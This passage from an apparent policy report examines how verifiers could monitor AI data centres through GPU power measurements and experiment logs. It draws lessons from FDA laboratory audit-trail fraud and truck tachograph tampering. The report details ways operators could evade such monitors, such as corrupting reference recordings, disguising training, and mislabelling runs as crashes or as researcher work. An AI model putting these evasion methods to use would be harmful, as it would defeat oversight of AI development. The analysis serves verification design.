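Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings while the GPU was idle, answering prompts, training a small 168-million-parameter language model, or doing work unrelated to AI. In the test, the operator had declared that the GPU would only answer prompts or sit idle, so all training was prohibited.

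Kimpson taught the software to recognise the declared work rather than to recognise training. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each for how unusual it was. It flagged any window that scored above a threshold, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

On recordings from the development stage, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran the monitor on recordings from a separate test day, which contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. It caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

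The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.3 of those hours and answered prompts for only about half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms in that half hour, but a test that short is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs, so a verifier would need a much lower rate or a quick way to dismiss false alarms.

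An alarm means only that the GPU did something its operator hadn't declared. It doesn't show that anyone trained a model, because the monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time when the GPU did work unrelated to AI, and it flagged a training program that threw away every change to the model.

This approach suits a data centre that is allowed to do only a few kinds of work. The invented developer's cluster is allowed to train models, and its researchers write new programs every day. If the verifier left training out of the declared work, the alarm would go off almost constantly. If the verifier included it, the monitor would accept hidden experiments that looked like permitted ones. The method could still help with GPUs that the developer declares idle or broken, such as the eight-GPU server that an administrator has taken out of Slurm.

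### A corrupted reference recording

The monitor compares the GPU with a reference recording of declared work. The verifier makes this recording on the operator's own GPU, which gives the operator a chance to corrupt it.

Some mistakes are easy to notice. When Kimpson left all idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

A monitor can also fail silently. Kimpson fitted the software to declared work using one set of recordings and set the threshold using another. The second set contained 340 windows, about 28 minutes, and Kimpson put the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded. If the operator secretly trained a model for 90 seconds while the verifier made this second set of recordings, that would add 18 windows with very high scores, just over 5% of the new total. The threshold would then rise into the range of scores that training produces.

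After this change, the monitor missed all of the hidden training that most resembled declared work. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work, because a higher threshold makes every alarm less likely, so a verifier would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The monitor can also miss training if the recordings it learns from contain some. When ordinary training of a complete model made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor treated such training as normal and flagged none of it.

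The verifier can test the monitor by having the GPU train openly and checking for an alarm. This would expose some faulty monitors. In one case, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training when it should have flagged all of it. But after the 90 seconds of secret training, the monitor would have passed the test, because it still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training, which scores higher than disguised training. Kimpson recommends testing with work that closely resembles the declared work, and making the recordings only when the operator can't train.

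The verifier also has to repeat the recordings over several days. In a smaller check, a reference recorded in a single session led to flags on 29% of the same kind of declared work run on other days.

Kimpson tested one small model on one GPU and didn't test whether one probe could monitor several GPUs. Kimpson also didn't tailor the disguises to the monitor, as a well-funded operator probably would. The experiment is good evidence that measurements from a power cable can distinguish a few known kinds of work, but only weak evidence about how the method would perform across a data centre.

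### What the electricity meter can rule out

A meter for the whole site gives much less detail, but its readings can put an upper bound on total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the invented developer would use up to 21,600 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If the meter shows no more than that, the site can't have run another 5,000 GPUs at full power.

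Power measurements can help reveal chips that the developer never declared. Another 500 GPUs in the same building would add half a megawatt, or 5%, to its power use. If the developer put them in a different building, they would appear on a different meter, which the verifier would first have to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a 10-megawatt load doesn't stand out among those of other industrial users, the verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation, and an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power.

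Power measurements could also help expose hidden experiments that the developer recorded as idle time. If a busy GPU and its share of the cooling use half a kilowatt more than an idle one, the 2.16 million hidden GPU-hours would add 1,080 megawatt-hours, or about 5% of the site's maximum. But the developer could plausibly attribute the extra electricity to the work it did record, because some computations use much more energy than others.

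Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. Let C be the number of operations the operator declares, r the energy each one takes, and E0 the energy the machine uses for everything else. An honest operator's total is

E = r × C + E0

The verifier doesn't know r or E0 exactly, so it has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. A cheater can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. If each hidden operation takes energy r_h, the number of them is at most

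((r_max − r_min) × C + (E0_max − E0_min)) / r_h

On an Nvidia A100 GPU, declared operations in a common 16-bit number format each used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Hidden operations in an 8-bit format used as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

In the worst case, the operator declares that the GPU was 42% busy, and the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the GPU's peak speed is twice as high in the 8-bit format. This worst case assumes that every factor favors the cheater at once. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work on a real GPU without using more energy than an honest run, they managed 41%.

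To lower the limit to 5.9%, the verifier would have to re-run the declared work, know the GPU's clock speed and how the work used its memory, and narrow down the energy used for everything else. It would also have to assume that the hidden work resembled one of two language-model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. No method for checking the clock speed is ready to use. The measurements come from a counter inside the GPU, and nobody has yet worked out the limit for a whole data centre, where cooling adds further uncertainty.

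If 5.9% did apply to the invented developer's cluster, the gap would be about 1.3 million GPU-hours. The full 2.16 million hidden GPU-hours would exceed that and might be noticed. The secret eight-GPU project's 17,280 GPU-hours would be less than a seventieth of the gap and could go unnoticed.

### The rhythm of a training run

Power readings taken several times a second contain more information than a quarterly total. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed software to detect this rhythm.

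In simulated power readings, the software detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator hadn't tried to conceal. It needed five minutes of data from a meter that took at least two readings a second, and it wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings without a large training run. It still detected at least 87% of day-long runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real data centre, where other machines with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms.

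The method is designed to find one dominant training run. The simulated data centre also had four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together accounted for 10% of peak power. They appeared in every recording, with or without a large run, so the software had to ignore them. Most of the invented developer's experiments would belong to this background.

### Kilowatt-hours and gigabytes don't count experiments

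Even an accurate power meter couldn't show how many experiments the developer ran. The developer could merge its experiment records in pairs without changing its electricity use or total GPU-hours. It could also record experiments as training without changing its electricity use, if both keep the chips equally busy.

The amount of network traffic is an even worse guide, because it depends mostly on the size of the files. If each experiment sent out 100 kilobytes of results, a quarter's 43,200 experiments would produce 4.3 gigabytes. Copying one checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example to another site would send 12 terabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much.

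Network taps and power measurements don't show who designed an experiment. A job that tests twelve learning rates uses the same electricity and sends back the same results whether a person or an agent chose the rates. Agents use compute while they plan, but a GPU running a research agent can draw the same power as one generating code for a customer.

The content of the traffic could reveal more than its volume. If prompts and job commands crossed a tap, the computers in the closed environment could read a random sample and estimate how often an agent had launched a job. But that estimate could misrepresent who did the work. The agent would appear to have done it if a researcher had told it exactly which twelve rates to test, and the researcher would appear to have done it if they had typed in twelve rates that the agent had suggested earlier.

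## Drug-laboratory audit trails and truck tachographs

AI developers in the United States and the EU don't yet have to keep a complete log of their experiments for a regulator, so no one has seen how they would try to evade such a requirement. Drug laboratories and truck drivers have kept compulsory records for decades, and some of them have had strong reasons to falsify them. A laboratory that reports a failed test may have to destroy a batch of medicine, and a driver who records every hour at the wheel may have to stop before reaching the customer.

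### What a chromatograph records

Before a company sells a batch of medicine, its laboratory tests samples for strength and purity, often by high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a tube packed with fine particles, which slow different substances by different amounts. A detector records a peak as each substance comes out, and the area of the peak indicates how much there was. Gas chromatography (GC) does the same with vaporised samples. Each portion that goes into the instrument is called an *injection*, and a series of injections is a *sequence*.

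The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies keep laboratory results electronically if they follow a 1997 rule called Part 11. The current text, eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires an *audit trail*, a secure, time-stamped list of each time someone creates, changes or deletes a record. The computer must write this list automatically, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA read and copy it.

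Part 11 distinguishes closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records also control access to the computer, from open systems, in which they don't. Only open systems need extra measures such as encryption and digital signatures, and only when circumstances make them necessary. Neither kind has to use hash chains or outside witnesses. The rule therefore treats a company's control of its own computers as a safeguard, but that control is the main problem for a verifier who suspects the whole company.

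The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency applies its record rules for current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). Under this guidance, the audit trail of an HPLC test should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to measure the peaks and any later recalculation. The software should save each injection when it ends, even if someone aborted it. People responsible for the results should not be able to alter files and settings.

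The guidance also describes a way to check that paper records are complete. A laboratory can issue numbered blank forms and later account for every number. This reveals discarded forms, but not tests that an analyst ran without a form.

The FDA prohibits *testing into compliance*, or repeating a test until it gives the desired result. Suppose that a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test because of measurement error. If the laboratory tests it five times and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The agency's guidance warns against disguising such tests as warm-up runs for the instrument. A laboratory may reject a result as invalid only if it documents a scientific reason and keeps the rejected result.

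### Seven injections where the procedure required six

In January 2016 the Chongqing Pharma Research Institute in China injected a standard solution into one of its instruments several times to check that the results agreed. The procedure required six injections. According to the FDA warning letter *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd. MARCS-CMS 515080* (2017), the laboratory made seven, and the audit trail showed that somebody had permanently deleted the last result. An analyst told the investigator that the laboratory routinely made extra injections and then deleted any undesirable result.

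The deletion destroyed the result but left evidence that the injection had taken place, much as K-Veritas's anchors preserve evidence that a failed run took place. The investigators found other deleted injections, and whole deleted sequences, in the same way. The laboratory had recorded only passing results in its logbooks and used those results to decide which batches to release. The FDA warned that it might withhold approvals and refuse the institute's products at the border. It also asked for an investigation, including interviews with current and former employees.

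### Trial injections in Illinois

A more recent letter, the FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), describes an October 2025 inspection of a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois. Ava's analysts made "trial injections" of real samples before the official test. In one gas chromatography test, the first trial result fell outside the permitted range. After a second trial, the analyst repeated the injections from a different position in the instrument, got a result within the range and reported that one. Nobody investigated the failures or recorded in the laboratory notebook how the analyst had prepared the failed samples.

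Ava replied that the operator had broken company procedure by not recording the trial injection. But Ava's own gas chromatography (GC) procedure required a trial injection before each sequence and described it as "only for information purposes" and not part of the raw data. In effect, this let the company leave inconvenient tests out of its records. An AI developer could do the same with a rule that debugging runs don't count as experiments, and its researchers might follow the rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

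Ava had not hidden the trials well, and the investigators found the measurements on the laboratory's systems. An activity log covering almost two years also recorded when an HPLC instrument had drawn a sample from the trial position. The investigators found deleted GC sequences in a computer's recycle bin as well. Analysts shared a username and password for HPLC equipment and had administrator rights that let them change and delete data.

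In another case, the investigators compared two records for an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. The instrument's audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but its daily usage log showed that analysts had tested drugs on it during that time. An analyst said that the system often crashed, which may fully explain the gap, but from the audit trail alone the instrument would have appeared idle. A cluster operator could likewise blame a crash for a week without Slurm records.

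The FDA told Ava to provide an independent review of all its trial injections from the previous five years, and of every failed result that Ava had dismissed as invalid in the previous three. It also wanted Ava to commit to at least two years of annual audits by a consultant. This would cost Ava far more than recording the trials would have.

Laboratories had used trial injections in this way long before. BioPharm International's *Wockhardt Receives FDA Warning Letter* reported a similar practice at two of Wockhardt's plants in India in 2013. Wockhardt's managers confirmed that the company had deleted some of the data.

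### Audit trails that start the day before the inspection

Some laboratories left the audit trail off. At a plant of the Indian manufacturer Divi's Laboratories, some systems had no audit trail until the day before an inspection began in November 2016, according to the FDA's *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II) MARCS-CMS 518434* (2017). One of the systems that lacked proper controls belonged to the research and development laboratory, but Divi's had also used it for tests that supported official filings.

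The investigators asked for the audit trails of every chromatography system that tested drugs for the American market. Divi's gave them spreadsheets with highlighted cells, inconsistent date formats and no timestamps. Direct exports from the software would have had timestamps, consistent dates and no highlighting. The company then said it could not provide the originals and gave no reasonable explanation. The investigators also found at least one of the requested records shredded in the trash. Even a nightly hash lodged with an outside party could not have filled in the months when the software recorded nothing.

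The FDA put the plant on import alert in March 2017, which allowed it to stop the plant's products at the border, and sent the warning letter in April. In November the FDA wrote that Divi's appeared to have corrected the problems, and left later inspections to check whether the corrections lasted. Such corrections don't always last. RAPS's *FDA warns Indian testing firm, two device makers and a university lab* describes a Delhi testing laboratory, the Shriram Institute for Industrial Research, that switched on its HPLC audit trails just before an October 2019 inspection. The FDA had cited it for the same violation after a 2016 inspection.

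Even a running audit trail depends on the computer's clock. According to another FDA letter, reproduced by the software company Ofni Systems, analysts admitted to setting the clock back and repeating tests. They then overwrote or deleted the first results, and the company reported only passing results. The analysts shared a login, so the system did not record which of them had done this.

Divi's had also set its HPLC software to ignore peaks during four periods of an analysis, which could hide impurities. The test was in the record, but the settings determined what it appeared to show. Such settings can be hard to judge because honest analysts also have to decide where a peak begins and ends. *Peak Integration of Electropherograms in GMP and Research Labs* notes that laboratories traditionally left this to the analyst's experience and common sense and rarely wrote the rules down. A developer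 deciding whether a run is "training" or "evaluation" has similar freedom if nobody has written down what the categories mean.

### What laboratories did once deletions left a trace

The trade publication Pharma Excipients' *FDA Recap of Warning Letters, Import Alerts and Non-Compliances 2017* found that fewer cases that year involved missing audit trails, while the FDA increasingly criticised companies for mishandling failed results. At a Fresenius plant in India, for example, investigators found that employees had halted HPLC tests and declared them invalid. An analyst who can no longer erase a bad result without trace can still stop the test early and blame the equipment. The next year's guidance called for laboratories to record and investigate aborted injections.

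This is useful evidence of how people adapt to a protected record, although it comes from one compilation and the older methods never disappeared. Ava, for example, still had shared logins and deleted files in 2025. An AI developer whose tracker no longer allowed deletions might similarly start labeling unwelcome runs as crashes. So many cluster jobs fail anyway that a verifier would struggle to pick out the false crash labels.

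It is harder to say how common falsification is. *Data integrity is 'biggest issue' for drug, API firms during inspections* (Craven, 2024) reports that an FDA official called data integrity the biggest issue that investigators identify. But *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) reviewed 85 letters to makers of finished drugs and found that only 15% raised data-integrity concerns. The share was 60% for Indian sites, 21% for Chinese ones and 10% for American ones. These figures don't measure how many laboratories cheat, because the FDA inspects riskier sites more often, a data-integrity problem can be carelessness, and a laboratory that hides its falsification well doesn't receive a letter.

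### Sixty hours a year, and an inspectorate

When the FDA issued Part 11 in 1997, it expected only 50 organisations to spend time on the required recordkeeping, a total of 8,000 hours a year. It also expected no net cost to industry, since companies could stay with paper if electronic records weren't worth the trouble. By 2003 the FDA had acknowledged concerns that some interpretations of the rule would make compliance cost far more than expected.

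The estimate has since grown to 300,000 hours a year for 5,000 organisations, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2024). That is 60 hours each, or about a week and a half of one person's time. The estimate is probably a poor guide to what a large laboratory spends, because the FDA assumes no capital, operating or maintenance costs. For an AI developer that already runs a scheduler and a tracker, writing the procedures would likewise cost little compared with changing the software and reviewing its records.

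Inspections cost the government much more. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 13,711 drug sites and 29,178 medical-device sites registered in fiscal 2025. The agency carried out 3,732 manufacturing inspections of such sites that year, about one for every eleven or twelve sites. Of these inspections, 355 followed a complaint or another reason to suspect a problem. The inspections used about $221 million of the agency's budget, or roughly $59,000 each, not counting later enforcement work or the fees companies pay towards the programme.

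At that price, inspecting 20 AI developers four times a year would cost about $4.7 million. Inspectors who understand training clusters would probably earn more than the average FDA investigator, and recruiting them would be harder than paying for the inspections. Even several times $4.7 million would be small compared with what the developers spend on chips.

### A sealed recorder in the cab

A laboratory's analysts often control the computer that records their work, but the law denies truck drivers and owners that control over the device that records driving. EU rules normally limit truck drivers to nine hours of driving a day, or ten twice a week, and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Since May 2006, newly registered trucks above 3.5 tonnes have generally needed a digital tachograph to record compliance. It replaced a device that scratched the truck's speed onto a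 paper disc.

The recorder, called the *vehicle unit*, sits in a sealed case in the cab. A *motion sensor* on the gearbox signals to it when the truck is moving and how fast. Each driver has a smart card, the *driver card*, which identifies them to the unit and stores at least the last 28 days of their activity, or 56 days on the newest cards. The vehicle unit stores about a year of data.

A record of a day's driving comes about as follows:

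1. An approved workshop pairs the sensor with the vehicle unit, so that the two can exchange encrypted messages. The secret key for pairing comes in two halves, one in the unit and one on the workshop's own card, so a truck owner can't simply pair a different sensor.
2. The workshop calibrates the tachograph, seals its connections, and inspects it again at least every two years.
3. The driver inserts the driver card. The unit records driving automatically whenever the truck moves, while the driver selects whether time at a standstill is rest or other work.
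4. An officer inserts a control card and downloads the data. The unit signs them with a secret key, and the officer's software checks the signature through certificates that lead back to the European Commission.

A company that edited a downloaded file would invalidate its signature. The tachograph is fairly similar to the signed compute meter that a chip might one day contain. An outside manufacturer builds the tachograph, the owner doesn't hold the signing key, and the device records activity automatically.

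### False motion, borrowed cards and missing power

If the motion sensor falsely signals that a moving truck is standing still, the vehicle unit records a rest period and signs it as usual. This is a false entry in the terms used earlier, but nobody has to type it in or break any encryption.

An officer can expose such an entry with a record from another source. Suppose toll data show that a truck covered 900 kilometres in a day, while the tachograph shows nine hours of driving. The truck would have needed to average 100 kilometres an hour, but EU law requires heavy trucks to have a limiter set to 90 at most. At a more realistic average of 75, the driver would have been at the wheel for 12 hours. Officers can also use fuel receipts and delivery notes for this check.

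A driver who has reached the daily driving limit can also keep driving on a colleague's card. The unit then records the truck's movement correctly but attributes the driving to the wrong person. EU countries issue only one valid card to each driver and exchange data to catch duplicates, but this doesn't stop two people from sharing a card. An officer who stops the truck can compare the card with the person behind the wheel. A log of AI research could likewise attribute an agent's jobs to a researcher if the agent launched them through the researcher's login, and an inspector couldn't make the same in-person check.

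Disconnecting the device is the crudest method. A vehicle unit can't record driving without power, but it logs the interruption when power returns. The gap is suspicious if the truck moved in the meantime, though it might have an innocent cause, like the blank week at Ava.

The EU's list of the most serious infringements for transport companies includes using a device that can alter tachograph records and carrying goods with a driver who uses someone else's card. A company can lose its licence to operate for either.

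### What the smart tachograph changed

Regulators responded to false sensor input by adding measurements. Since October 2012, new vehicle units have had to check the motion sensor against a second, independent source of motion data and record an event if the two disagree. The *smart tachograph*, compulsory in newly registered trucks since June 2019, also uses satellite positioning to record where the truck is at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A second version, required in new trucks since August 2023, also records border crossings and can check that satellite signals are genuine.

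To keep a false record consistent, a cheat now has to falsify the readings of several instruments at once. But the additions do little to reveal when a driver is using someone else's card, because the truck's position is the same whoever is driving.

Smart tachographs also have a short-range radio, which lets officers read a few warning signs from a passing truck. These include a sensor fault, a power interruption, driving without a valid card, and a conflict between sources of motion data. EU law doesn't allow automatic fines based on these readings. Officers use the readings to choose which trucks to stop, and must delete them within three hours unless the data indicate possible manipulation or misuse. A compute meter could work similarly, by sending a verifier a few warning signs instead of a detailed history of each chip's activity.

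Roadside officers still find false sensor inputs, borrowed cards and disconnected devices. Their counts are a poor measure of how common cheating is, because officers tend to stop trucks that already look suspicious, and a check that misses cheating is counted as clean. EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, partly at the roadside and partly at company premises. A driver who cheats for one day will therefore probably not be checked for it, but the chance of being checked grows for a driver who cheats every week.

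The new design took a long time to reach older trucks. The EU adopted the law that introduced the smart tachograph in 2014, and trucks on international routes had until 2025 to replace their earlier devices with its second version. Old AI chips could present the same problem for a decade, although data centres tend to replace chips sooner than haulage firms replace trucks.

### Where AI research differs

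The laboratories in the FDA's letters mostly ran real tests and kept the results out of the official record. A truck driver who feeds a tachograph false sensor input produces an official record with a valid signature but a wrong measurement. The hypothetical developer's 21,600 unlogged experiments, like runs made outside K-Veritas, resemble the laboratories' trial injections. Tampering with the inputs to a GPU's usage meter would be closer to what such drivers do.

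| | Drug laboratory | Truck | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that inspectors count | Injections and batches | Minutes of driving | None agreed |
| Who controls the recorder | Usually the laboratory | Approved workshops | The developer |
| What inspectors can compare it with | Usage logs, notebooks, the drug itself | Tolls, fuel, satellite positions | Bills, power use, re-run training |
| Who inspects | FDA investigators | Police and transport inspectors | No established inspectorate |

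Besides reading audit trails, the FDA's investigators questioned analysts, looked in recycle bins and asked for original files while standing next to the instruments. The agency could also block imports from any company that refused to cooperate. A verifier of AI research who received only a signed log would have none of these advantages. Inspectors would first need a legal right to enter data centres and question staff, and there would have to be a penalty for developers who refused.

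AI developers also have different incentives from drug laboratories, because an AI experiment is useful without anyone's approval. A laboratory has to show the FDA at least one official test result to sell its medicine.

The lack of an agreed unit may be harder to fix. The written procedure at Chongqing required six injections, so the seventh was immediately suspicious. Research has no such number, and a researcher can properly try twelve learning rates and keep the best one, whereas keeping the best of twelve tests on a drug batch is cheating.
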